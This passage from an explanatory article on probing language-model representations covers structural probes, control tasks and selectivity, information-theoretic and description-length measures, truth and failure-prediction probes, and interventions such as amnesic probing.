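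High probe scores also did not always go with better results on practical tasks such as classifying reviews. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector, those with high probe scores for identifying words tended to do better on all the practical tasks, but those with high scores for sentence length did worse on most of them.

### Testing an account of a calculation

A probe can also follow a value that changes as the network works. Hupkes and colleagues, who called their probes "diagnostic classifiers", did this with the small recurrent network whose plots had left them unsure how it worked out sums. They wrote down two procedures it might be following. In the recursive procedure, the network works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. In the cumulative one, it keeps a running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. The procedures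 give different values partway through. In

5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)

the recursive value just after the 3 is −1, the result of the inner bracket. The cumulative value is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues trained a probe to predict the values for each procedure from the network's activations at every step. They made it linear so that it would read out the values rather than compute them. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the network was currently adding or subtracting, with 93% accuracy on expressions with nine numbers.

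Comparing two specific accounts is more informative than reporting one high score, because a probe of the same type had the same chance to succeed with either. The network apparently did something like keeping a running total, but the match with the cumulative procedure was only approximate. The probe did badly on expressions whose brackets pile up on the right, which the procedure should handle easily. Its predictions also changed gradually where the procedure's values jump and then stay constant.

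### Recovering a whole parse tree

Most probes predict one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a model's representations contain the entire grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency parse tree represents this structure by linking each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's introduction to the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away because the chef was out of food.

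The number of links between every pair of words is enough to rebuild the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because words at distance 1 are neighbours in it. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a way to measure distance between word representations that would match distance in the tree. Representations contain much besides grammar, so the probe first applies a learned table of weights B, which can stretch, rotate or discard directions. The distance between words i and j is then

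d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

which is the ordinary squared distance after the transformation. Training adjusts B, and nothing else, to minimise

Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

where s runs over the sentences, n_s is the number of words in a sentence and d_T counts the links in the correct tree. The same B has to serve every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than plain distance, and geometry suggests why. In the tree, "was" links to "chef", and "chef" links to "ran". If "was" is at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "ran" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 for each linked pair and 2 for "was" and "ran", which equal the number of links between the words. The plain distance between "was" and "ran" is only 1.41. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances match the link counts across a whole tree if every link has its own perpendicular direction.

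To get a tree for a new sentence, a program calculates the distance between each pair of words and joins the closest pair. It goes on adding the next-shortest link, skipping any that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. This gives the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links it contains, regardless of their direction or type, and researchers call it UUAS, for undirected unlabelled attachment score. Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a language model from 2018 built on LSTMs, using newspaper text that linguists had parsed:

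| Representation | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7% |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The first row is high because about half of all links join neighbouring words. The untrained LSTM is the fairest comparison for ELMo because the two have the same size and input and differ only in training. ELMo scores 17 points higher. A second probe of the same kind predicted each word's depth in the tree. Depth gives the missing direction of each link, since the deeper of two linked words depends on the other. This probe found the word at the top of the tree in 90% of sentences for BERT-large and 64% for the untrained LSTM.

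Giving the transformation B more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 or 1,024, did not improve the trees, so only a fairly small part of the representation matters for this task.

A probe of a different form can extract better trees. In 2020, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* reported that a conventional parser of the same size got more links right than Hewitt and Manning's probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected something like this, since a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better. They wanted to test the narrower claim that distances in the representation correspond to distances in the tree. The comparison shows that the 82.5% figure does not measure all the syntax in BERT.

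The structural probe also has trouble with the kind of sentence that made agreement a popular test. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained it on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and tested it on 80,000 artificial sentences. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", although only "keys" is its subject. This happened more when the two nouns had the same number, so the verb's form probably helps to identify the subject when they differ. Hewitt's introduction had shown BERT-large keeping subject and verb close together despite several nouns in between, but it used only four sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found the problem somewhat milder in BERT.

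Distance alone accounted for much of the loss in accuracy. Putting three words between subject and verb reduced it by about 40 percentage points, even when the extra words were adverbs. The predictability of the words made little difference, and the probe still did far better than the untransformed activations or a baseline based on word distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues could not determine whether the probe or the models caused the errors. The probe may be biased because most links in its training sentences join neighbouring words. The models may store syntax along curves that a linear map distorts, or they may not represent these sentences correctly.

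Researchers still use the structural probe to compare models. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) applied it to every layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after adding information from parse trees. The scores rose mainly in the lower and upper layers. A comparison that uses the same probe and sentences throughout is safer than a claim about how much syntax either model contains.

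### The property has to come first

Every probe described so far required researchers to choose a property and find labels for it. Belinkov points out that this restricts research to properties that existing datasets cover, often only in English. Researchers also tend to choose properties they already think matter, which can bias their conclusions. Sparse autoencoders are not limited to properties chosen and labelled in advance.

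A probe can reveal distinctions that its labels leave out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used structural probes to study one that is missing from the standard labelling scheme, Universal Dependencies. In that scheme, the subject and verb of an embedded clause are the same distance apart whether the clause is finite, like "that she left", or infinitival, like "her to leave". In most layers of each of the 13 language models tested, the probe gave a smaller distance than in a baseline condition for finite clauses and a larger one for infinitival clauses. However, the researchers needed a linguistic theory that predicted the difference to know which sentences to compare.

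Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to let the categories come from the representations. They gave the probe only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, date, organisation and so on). The probe had to divide the "yes" cases into types by itself. In place of the single list of weights in logistic regression, it has N lists, one for each possible type:

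P(yes | h) = S / (1 + S), where S = Σ_i exp(w_i·h)

A phrase counts as a "yes" if it fits any of the types well, and the probe assigns it to the type with the largest w_i·h. Michael and colleagues allowed 32 types. This formula would let the probe put everything into one type, so they added two terms to the training loss, one to favour using many types across the data and one to favour assigning each phrase clearly to a single type.

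They then compared the types with the categories that human annotators had used, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Category | BERT-large | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's representations separate people from other entities, although no label marked people as a group. BERT's tend to group people with countries and nationalities. The annotators had distinguished numbers like "three" from numbers like "third", but in both models the probe separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones. An ordinary probe could not have revealed these groupings, because it can only predict the categories in its labels.

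Michael and colleagues regard a match with a known category as strong evidence, since the probe identified the category without labels for it. However, the method misses a lot. Averaged over entity types, the match for BERT was 0.50, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary probe trained on the full labels. Differences between models can also have mundane causes. For example, BERT splits rare words, including many names, into pieces, which may make people harder to group. The researcher still has to supply the yes-or-no question, and the types that emerge depend on it. The near-zero scores for laws and languages are therefore weak evidence that BERT does not distinguish them, and an ordinary probe might well show that it does.

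## When does a high probe score mean something?

Suppose a probe assigns the right part of speech to 87.8% of words, to use Belinkov's example. The model may have learned about parts of speech during training. But the score could also come from the words themselves, from the network's design, or from a probe powerful enough to learn the task on its own. Researchers have developed different comparisons to test these explanations.

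### Baselines and upper limits

The simplest comparison is with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. If 85% of the subjects in the test sentences are singular, a program that always answers "singular" scores 85%, and a probe that scores 87.8% is only slightly better. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the baseline is 50%, and the same probe score is a much larger improvement.

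A majority baseline ignores the input, so it can't show how accurate the probe would be using the words alone. To measure this, researchers train the same probe on simpler representations, usually word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found that a probe identified parts of speech with 91.3% accuracy from ELMo's word vectors and 97.8% from the first layer above them. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so most of the score requires no context.

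They then kept the word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones, and accuracy was still 95.7%. Random layers mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can probably learn from the mixture that a word after "the" is rarely a verb. Training those layers therefore added only about two percentage points. Training also added almost nothing on tense in Conneau and colleagues' experiments.

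Researchers also compare a probe's score with an upper limit, which can be human performance, the best published result, or the score of a separate network trained to predict the property directly from the text. If the labels contain so many mistakes that no system scores above 88%, then 87.8% is close to the best achievable score.

### Could the probe have memorised the answers?

None of these comparisons measures how much of the work the probe itself does. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to do so. Their control task for parts of speech uses the same 45 tags as the real task, but with random answers:

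1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a number.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict these tags.
4. Test it on new sentences.

Grammar can't help with this task. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess for words it never met in training. Hewitt and Liang define

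selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task and would have done much worse by memorising. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, in percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
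| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. Researchers often used probes of about this size and usually tried to limit them with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout did not make these probes more selective on parts of speech, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

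Choosing a probe is harder for a more complex task, predicting which other word each word depends on. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. However, the bilinear probe seems unable to capture some information about sentence structure, so Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that researchers should always choose it.

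Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' mistakes. The larger probe was better at distinguishing adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. The correct label is singular because the word is part of one company's name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "proper noun" and "plural" separately and then combined them. If so, the error came from how the probe used ELMo's information, and ELMo may never have combined the two properties.

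Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scores 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM running on the same word vectors. The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained network, but it has the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4 against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can easily recover the identity of the word from the untrained network and use it as a shortcut. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on what the model computed.

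This explanation also reveals a weakness in the measure, which is that the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The same linear probe scores about 76% on random tags with the untrained network and 65% with ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representations. A random tag depends on its word, and most representations make the word easy to identify.

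Control tasks also work best for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Few sentences occur twice, so memorising them would not help a probe on new ones.

### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as an attempt to measure how much information a representation R contains about a property T, such as a word's part of speech. Information theory defines this amount, the mutual information, as

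I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly for a real network. But a probe q gives a probability to each tag, and its average loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right tag, cannot be lower than H(T | R) except through sampling error. So

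I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss of q

A probe with a lower loss gives a closer estimate of how much information the representations contain about the tag. In their English data, the uncertainty about the tag is 3.61 bits and their probe on BERT has a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations contain at least 3.38 bits of this information. A deliberately weakened probe would give a lower, less accurate estimate.

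The same framework then leads to an awkward result. Processing data can't add information about anything, so BERT's representations contain no more information about parts of speech than the sentence S that BERT started from. They don't contain less either, provided that BERT never produces the same vector for two different inputs. With hundreds of finely varying numbers in each vector, a coincidence is extremely unlikely. In principle, someone could therefore work backwards from the representation to the sentence, which means that

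I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The proof assumes only that BERT gives different inputs different representations, which an untrained network normally does too. If we measure a model's knowledge of grammar by how much information about grammar its representations contain, then BERT, a network with random weights and the plain text all score the same. A perfect probe would measure how well English sentences determine the part of speech of their words, and would reveal nothing about the model.

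An encrypted letter also contains all the information in the original, but it is little use without the key. Most researchers want to know whether the model has made the information easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call on the field to define "ease of extraction" properly, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

For their experiments they replaced control tasks with control functions. A control function c removes something from the representation and leaves the labels alone. They used one that swaps BERT's vector for a fixed vector for the same word, from a program called fastText, so that the context disappears. The gain from context is then

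gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In English, fastText's vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT's left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61. BERT's gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and never exceeded 9%. In the other six, the estimate was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector reveals which word it belongs to, but the probes had too little training data to find everything in BERT's vectors. The experiment was designed to measure the amount of information, but it measured how easily the probes could extract it. On a second task, naming the grammatical relation between two linked words, BERT did better than fastText in every language, by 12% at most.

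Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity as a criterion. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Yet memorising words is part of learning a language. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't resolve Hewitt and Liang's concern that the probe, rather than the model, may have done the memorising.

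### Are the two kinds of control equivalent?

Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues alter the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two methods come to nearly the same thing. They start by splitting a probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. H(T) is the same for every probe and representation. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation, a probe that has learned the task well, or both. This supports Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy.

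If researchers measure selectivity by loss rather than accuracy, both control methods subtract the probe's loss on the real task from its loss on the control. The error of either method is then, apart from a constant, the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control. That error is small when the probe comes about equally close to the best possible predictions on both, but researchers can't check whether it does because they can't compute the KL terms.

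The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the label depends on the word and the word can usually be recovered from the representation. The equivalence therefore holds for an idealised control task.

Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two measures across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, and report that they "highly agree". However, the rank correlations between the measures are only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of the same control, but that is also very low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. In a review, Belinkov accepts the near-equivalence as both a theoretical and an empirical result, but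 these figures hardly support the empirical claim. They suggest that the choice between accuracy and loss affects the ranking of probes at least as much as the choice of control.

### Measuring the effort as well as the result

Zhang and Bowman noticed in 2018, according to Hewitt and Liang, that a probe identified parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained LSTM as from a trained one, but the untrained LSTM fell clearly behind when the probe had fewer training examples. Voita and Titov built a measure on this idea, reasoning that a property that is easy to extract should require few training examples, a small probe, or both.

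They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations x₁ to x_n, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to y_n. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no model, each label takes log₂ K bits. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the right label, an efficient code needs only −log₂ p bits to send that label. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

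Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, however. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. She sends the first block without a model. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain after each one. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{k=t₁+1}^{n} log₂ p_k

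where p_k is the probability that the probe gives to the right label for example k, after training on all the blocks before the one that contains it. The minus sign makes the sum positive, because the logarithm of a probability is negative.

For an invented example, take 100 words with four possible labels, sent in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first 10 labels cost 2 bits each. Suppose that a probe trained on them gives each right label in the second block a probability of 0.5, and that after training on 40 examples the probability rises to 0.9:

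10 × 2 + 30 × 1 + 60 × 0.15 ≈ 59 bits

Now give the same words random labels, as in a control task. After 10 examples the probe can do no better than guess, at 0.25, and after 40 it has memorised enough common words to reach 0.5:

10 × 2 + 30 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 bits

Sending all the labels without a model would take 200 bits. A probe trained on all 100 words might eventually score equally well on both tasks, but the random labels would still have taken more than twice as many bits to send because the probe learned them slowly.

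Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in thousands of bits, and sending the tags without a model would take over 5,000:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
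| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which would make selectivity negative. But the random tags had a much longer code length, which means they were much harder to learn. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe sizes, while code length was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Code length was also more stable when Voita and Titov restarted training from different random numbers, whereas the layer with the higher accuracy changed from the first to the second depending on the starting point.

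Their other version, the variational code, includes the probe itself in the code length and removes units that add more to the total than they save. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial and error that a small probe was enough, and here training produces the same result.

Description length still needs a baseline. In the experiment with random layers, encoding the real tags took 462 thousand bits with ELMo's word vectors, 294 thousand with random layers on top of them, and 192 thousand with the trained first layer. Random layers thus account for 168 of the 270 thousand bits saved. For labelling phrases, random layers reduced the code only from 1,149 to 1,081 thousand bits, while trained layers reduced it to 570 thousand, which is much better evidence that ELMo learned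 something about phrases during training. Code length also depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data, so comparisons make sense only when both stay the same.

Belinkov describes some alternatives. Pimentel and colleagues later proposed reporting accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex, and looking for those that are both simple and accurate. Other researchers avoid training a probe, for example by building a parse tree directly from attention weights or from the distances between word representations. These methods have no trained probe that could memorise the task, although the parsing algorithm still adds some complexity.

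### A test against random networks

Most comparisons with an untrained network use just one, and its score could be high or low by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test that uses many. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records a statistic T_obs, such as the probe's accuracy. The researcher then repeats it on B copies of the network with random weights, recording T₁ to T_B, and calculates

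p = (1 + number of copies with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps p above zero and the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

The paper's first example shows why such a test is needed. A probe on a BERT with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. As in Heap and colleagues' random networks, a word such as "terrible" still affects the model's representations in a recognisable way, which the probe can learn to associate with bad reviews.

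The paper applies the test to three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The third task used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which accounted for about 45% of the variance before passing through any layers. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network.

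The test measures what training added for one particular probe and dataset, so failing it does not show that the information is missing. The sentiment probes used only 1,000 sentences and averaged over all the words in each, and the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers. A larger sample or a better probe might have made the advantage significant. As the paper says about parts of speech, much of the information is already in the word vectors and survives the random layers.

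The choice of random network also affects what the comparison tests. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising all weights except the word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything to those vectors. Researchers should therefore report which kind they used.

### Does the score hold on new data?

A probe can do well in all of these comparisons and still fail elsewhere, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. For example, researchers train truth probes on representations of statements labelled true or false, hoping to find a direction in the activations that separates the two whatever the subject. A probe that finds such a direction from statements about geography should also work on statements about medicine.

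In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half contained "not", as in "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia". Negation makes it harder for a probe to do well just by detecting pairs of names that often occur together, because "not" reverses the right answer and leaves the names unchanged.

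Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither" because a model can't have learned whether they are true. They took three kinds of probe that separate true from false and added a statistical procedure that lets the probe leave a statement unclassified. These probes did moderately well on new statements from the dataset they were trained on. They did worse on the other datasets, where they often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. Some also gave confident labels at the words "the", "city" and "of", before there was any claim to classify.

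Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither", and uses every token in the statement, not only the last. It transferred better to new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would be if the two were ends of a single scale.

The comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because only the new probe was trained on "neither" statements. The invented names are another problem, since a probe could respond to "Staakess" as an unfamiliar string of letters without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that these statements need further validation. But even without the third category, the older probes' poor transfer between subjects is a problem.

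True/false labels record facts about the world, which the model may not have learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information either way. A probe trained on such labels can pick up patterns in the researchers' choice of statements that have little to do with what the model learned.

### Probes as detectors

Some probes are used as practical tools, for example to raise an alarm or choose which model should answer a question. Generalisation matters even more for these probes because they must work on the inputs they receive in practice, but they don't need to find information that the model itself uses. Google's probes for its Gemini models (2026) are a deployed example.

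Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using its activations before it began to answer. They compared the probes with two baselines that use only the text of the question: its length, and a linear model based on which words it contains. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over three sets of maths problems:

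| Model and method of answering | Linear probe | Words in the question | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, most common of five answers | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, most common of five | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
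| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, most common of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually clearly outperforms these simple measures of the text, so the activations contain useful information that the measures miss. In the third row, though, question length predicts better than the probe. The probes also got worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, even though the model solved more problems.

The baselines matter for another of their results. On competition problems with student data, linear probes predicted how hard people find each problem, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A baseline using only the words in the question reached 0.72 to 0.74, perhaps because some topics are harder than others. The probes' scores are therefore weaker evidence that the models represent human difficulty than they would seem without the baseline.

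Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each maths problem in one set to a suitable model, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. They found that the reliability of the probes limited the results more than the rule for choosing a model did. On programming problems, the baseline using only the question's words reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, and the best linear probe reached 0.91. A detector based on words alone doesn't need access to a model's activations, so a probe has to beat it by enough to justify getting that access.

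## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A probe used as a detector only has to predict well, but explaining a model's behaviour also requires knowing whether the information a probe decodes affects the output. Belinkov and Glass's survey gives an early example from machine translation. The English sentence "He made dinner" has two Spanish translations: "Hizo la comida" if he finished making it, and "Hacía la comida" if he was still making it. A translation network therefore has to choose between two past tenses that English does not distinguish. Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, trained a logistic regression probe on the vectors that such a network computed for English sentences. The probe predicted the correct tense with 90% accuracy, but only 79% of the translations used the correct tense, according to the survey.

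Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the network loses part of the information while it generates the translation. The probe's task was also easier, since it learned this one choice from labelled examples, while the network had to learn it as a small part of translating. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reported a similar result for an LSTM that had to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Probes could recover much of the necessary grammatical information even at words where the network produced the wrong suffix.

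### A property the model did not need

The property that these networks failed to express was at least somewhat useful to them. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe would also find a property that was useless for the model's task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network classify the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They also made one dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

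They then trained probes on the networks' sentence vectors, using separate sentences in which the property did vary. Guessing would give 50%. For an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe predicted tense with 82.9% accuracy when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. The corresponding figures were 79.5% and 78.8% for subject number, and 76.1% and 75.5% for object number.

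Much of this information, especially about tense, came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, as in Conneau and colleagues' experiments. When Ravichander and colleagues started training from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% on subject number, but both scores stayed above chance. In artificial tasks, networks also encoded properties that were pure noise with respect to the task.

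A high probe score does not show that a network needed the probed property to do its task. The trained network may still use the property, even if it did not need to learn it. Researchers can test this directly with an intervention, in which they change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, did this for number agreement, using an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. They first trained probes on 1,000 sentences to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. On sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb form, a probe on the second layer's memory cells was right 91% of the time on average. On sentences where it preferred the wrong form, the probe was right only 65% of the time. In those sentences, number was already harder to decode at the subject,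 before any attractor had appeared. This suggested where to intervene:

1. Run the LSTM up to the subject and stop.
2. Use probes to predict the verb's number from the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers.
3. Compare each prediction with the correct answer, and calculate which change in the activations would reduce the error fastest.
4. Move the activations a small step in that direction.
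5. Let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

With a logistic regression probe, the fourth step is

h ← h + η (z − P) w

where z is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, P is the probability the probe gives to "plural", and η sets the size of the step. Giulianelli and colleagues used η = 0.5. The rule is nearly the same as the one for training a probe, with the roles of h and w exchanged. Training changes the probe's weights and leaves the activations alone, while this intervention changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. Take the invented probe from earlier, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, and activations of (1.2, 0.3, −0.4) after a plural subject. One step moves the activations to about (1.4, 0.2, −0.35) and raises the probability of "plural" from 0.80 to 0.87.

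The test sentences had at least three words between subject and verb. On 41 sentences from real text, the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one 78.1% of the time without the intervention and 85.4% with it. On 369 nonsense variants, which kept the grammar but replaced the words, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the intervention and a lower one after it. The probabilities of the other words barely changed.

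Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect very large, but the percentages for the real sentences correspond to a rise from 32 correct to 35. The gain of 18 among the nonsense sentences is better evidence. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, so it cannot improve predictions on new text. But it does test whether the LSTM uses what the probe found, because pushing the activations along a pattern that the LSTM ignores should not have helped. The change also lasted, since probes on later words became more accurate too, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

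They did not report the effect of a push of the same size in a random direction. Such a push would be unlikely to correct many more verbs than it made wrong, but the comparison would have been worth making because there were so few sentences.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes information about a property from the model's representations instead of strengthening it. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, removing information about them should make its predictions worse.

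They deleted it with a method from *Null It Out* (2020). A linear probe bases its prediction on w·h, so it can only respond to differences along the direction w. Projecting h onto the space perpendicular to w removes those differences:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe can only guess. For a property with many values, the probe has a list of weights for each value, and the projection removes all those directions together.

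One projection is rarely enough. Suppose that a layer has two units, that plural nouns give (3, 1) and singular nouns give (−2, 0), and that the probe has learned w = (1, 1). It gives the plural a score of 4 and the singular a score of −2. Since ‖w‖² = 2, the projection changes the two representations as follows:

(3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1)

(−2, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (−1, 1)

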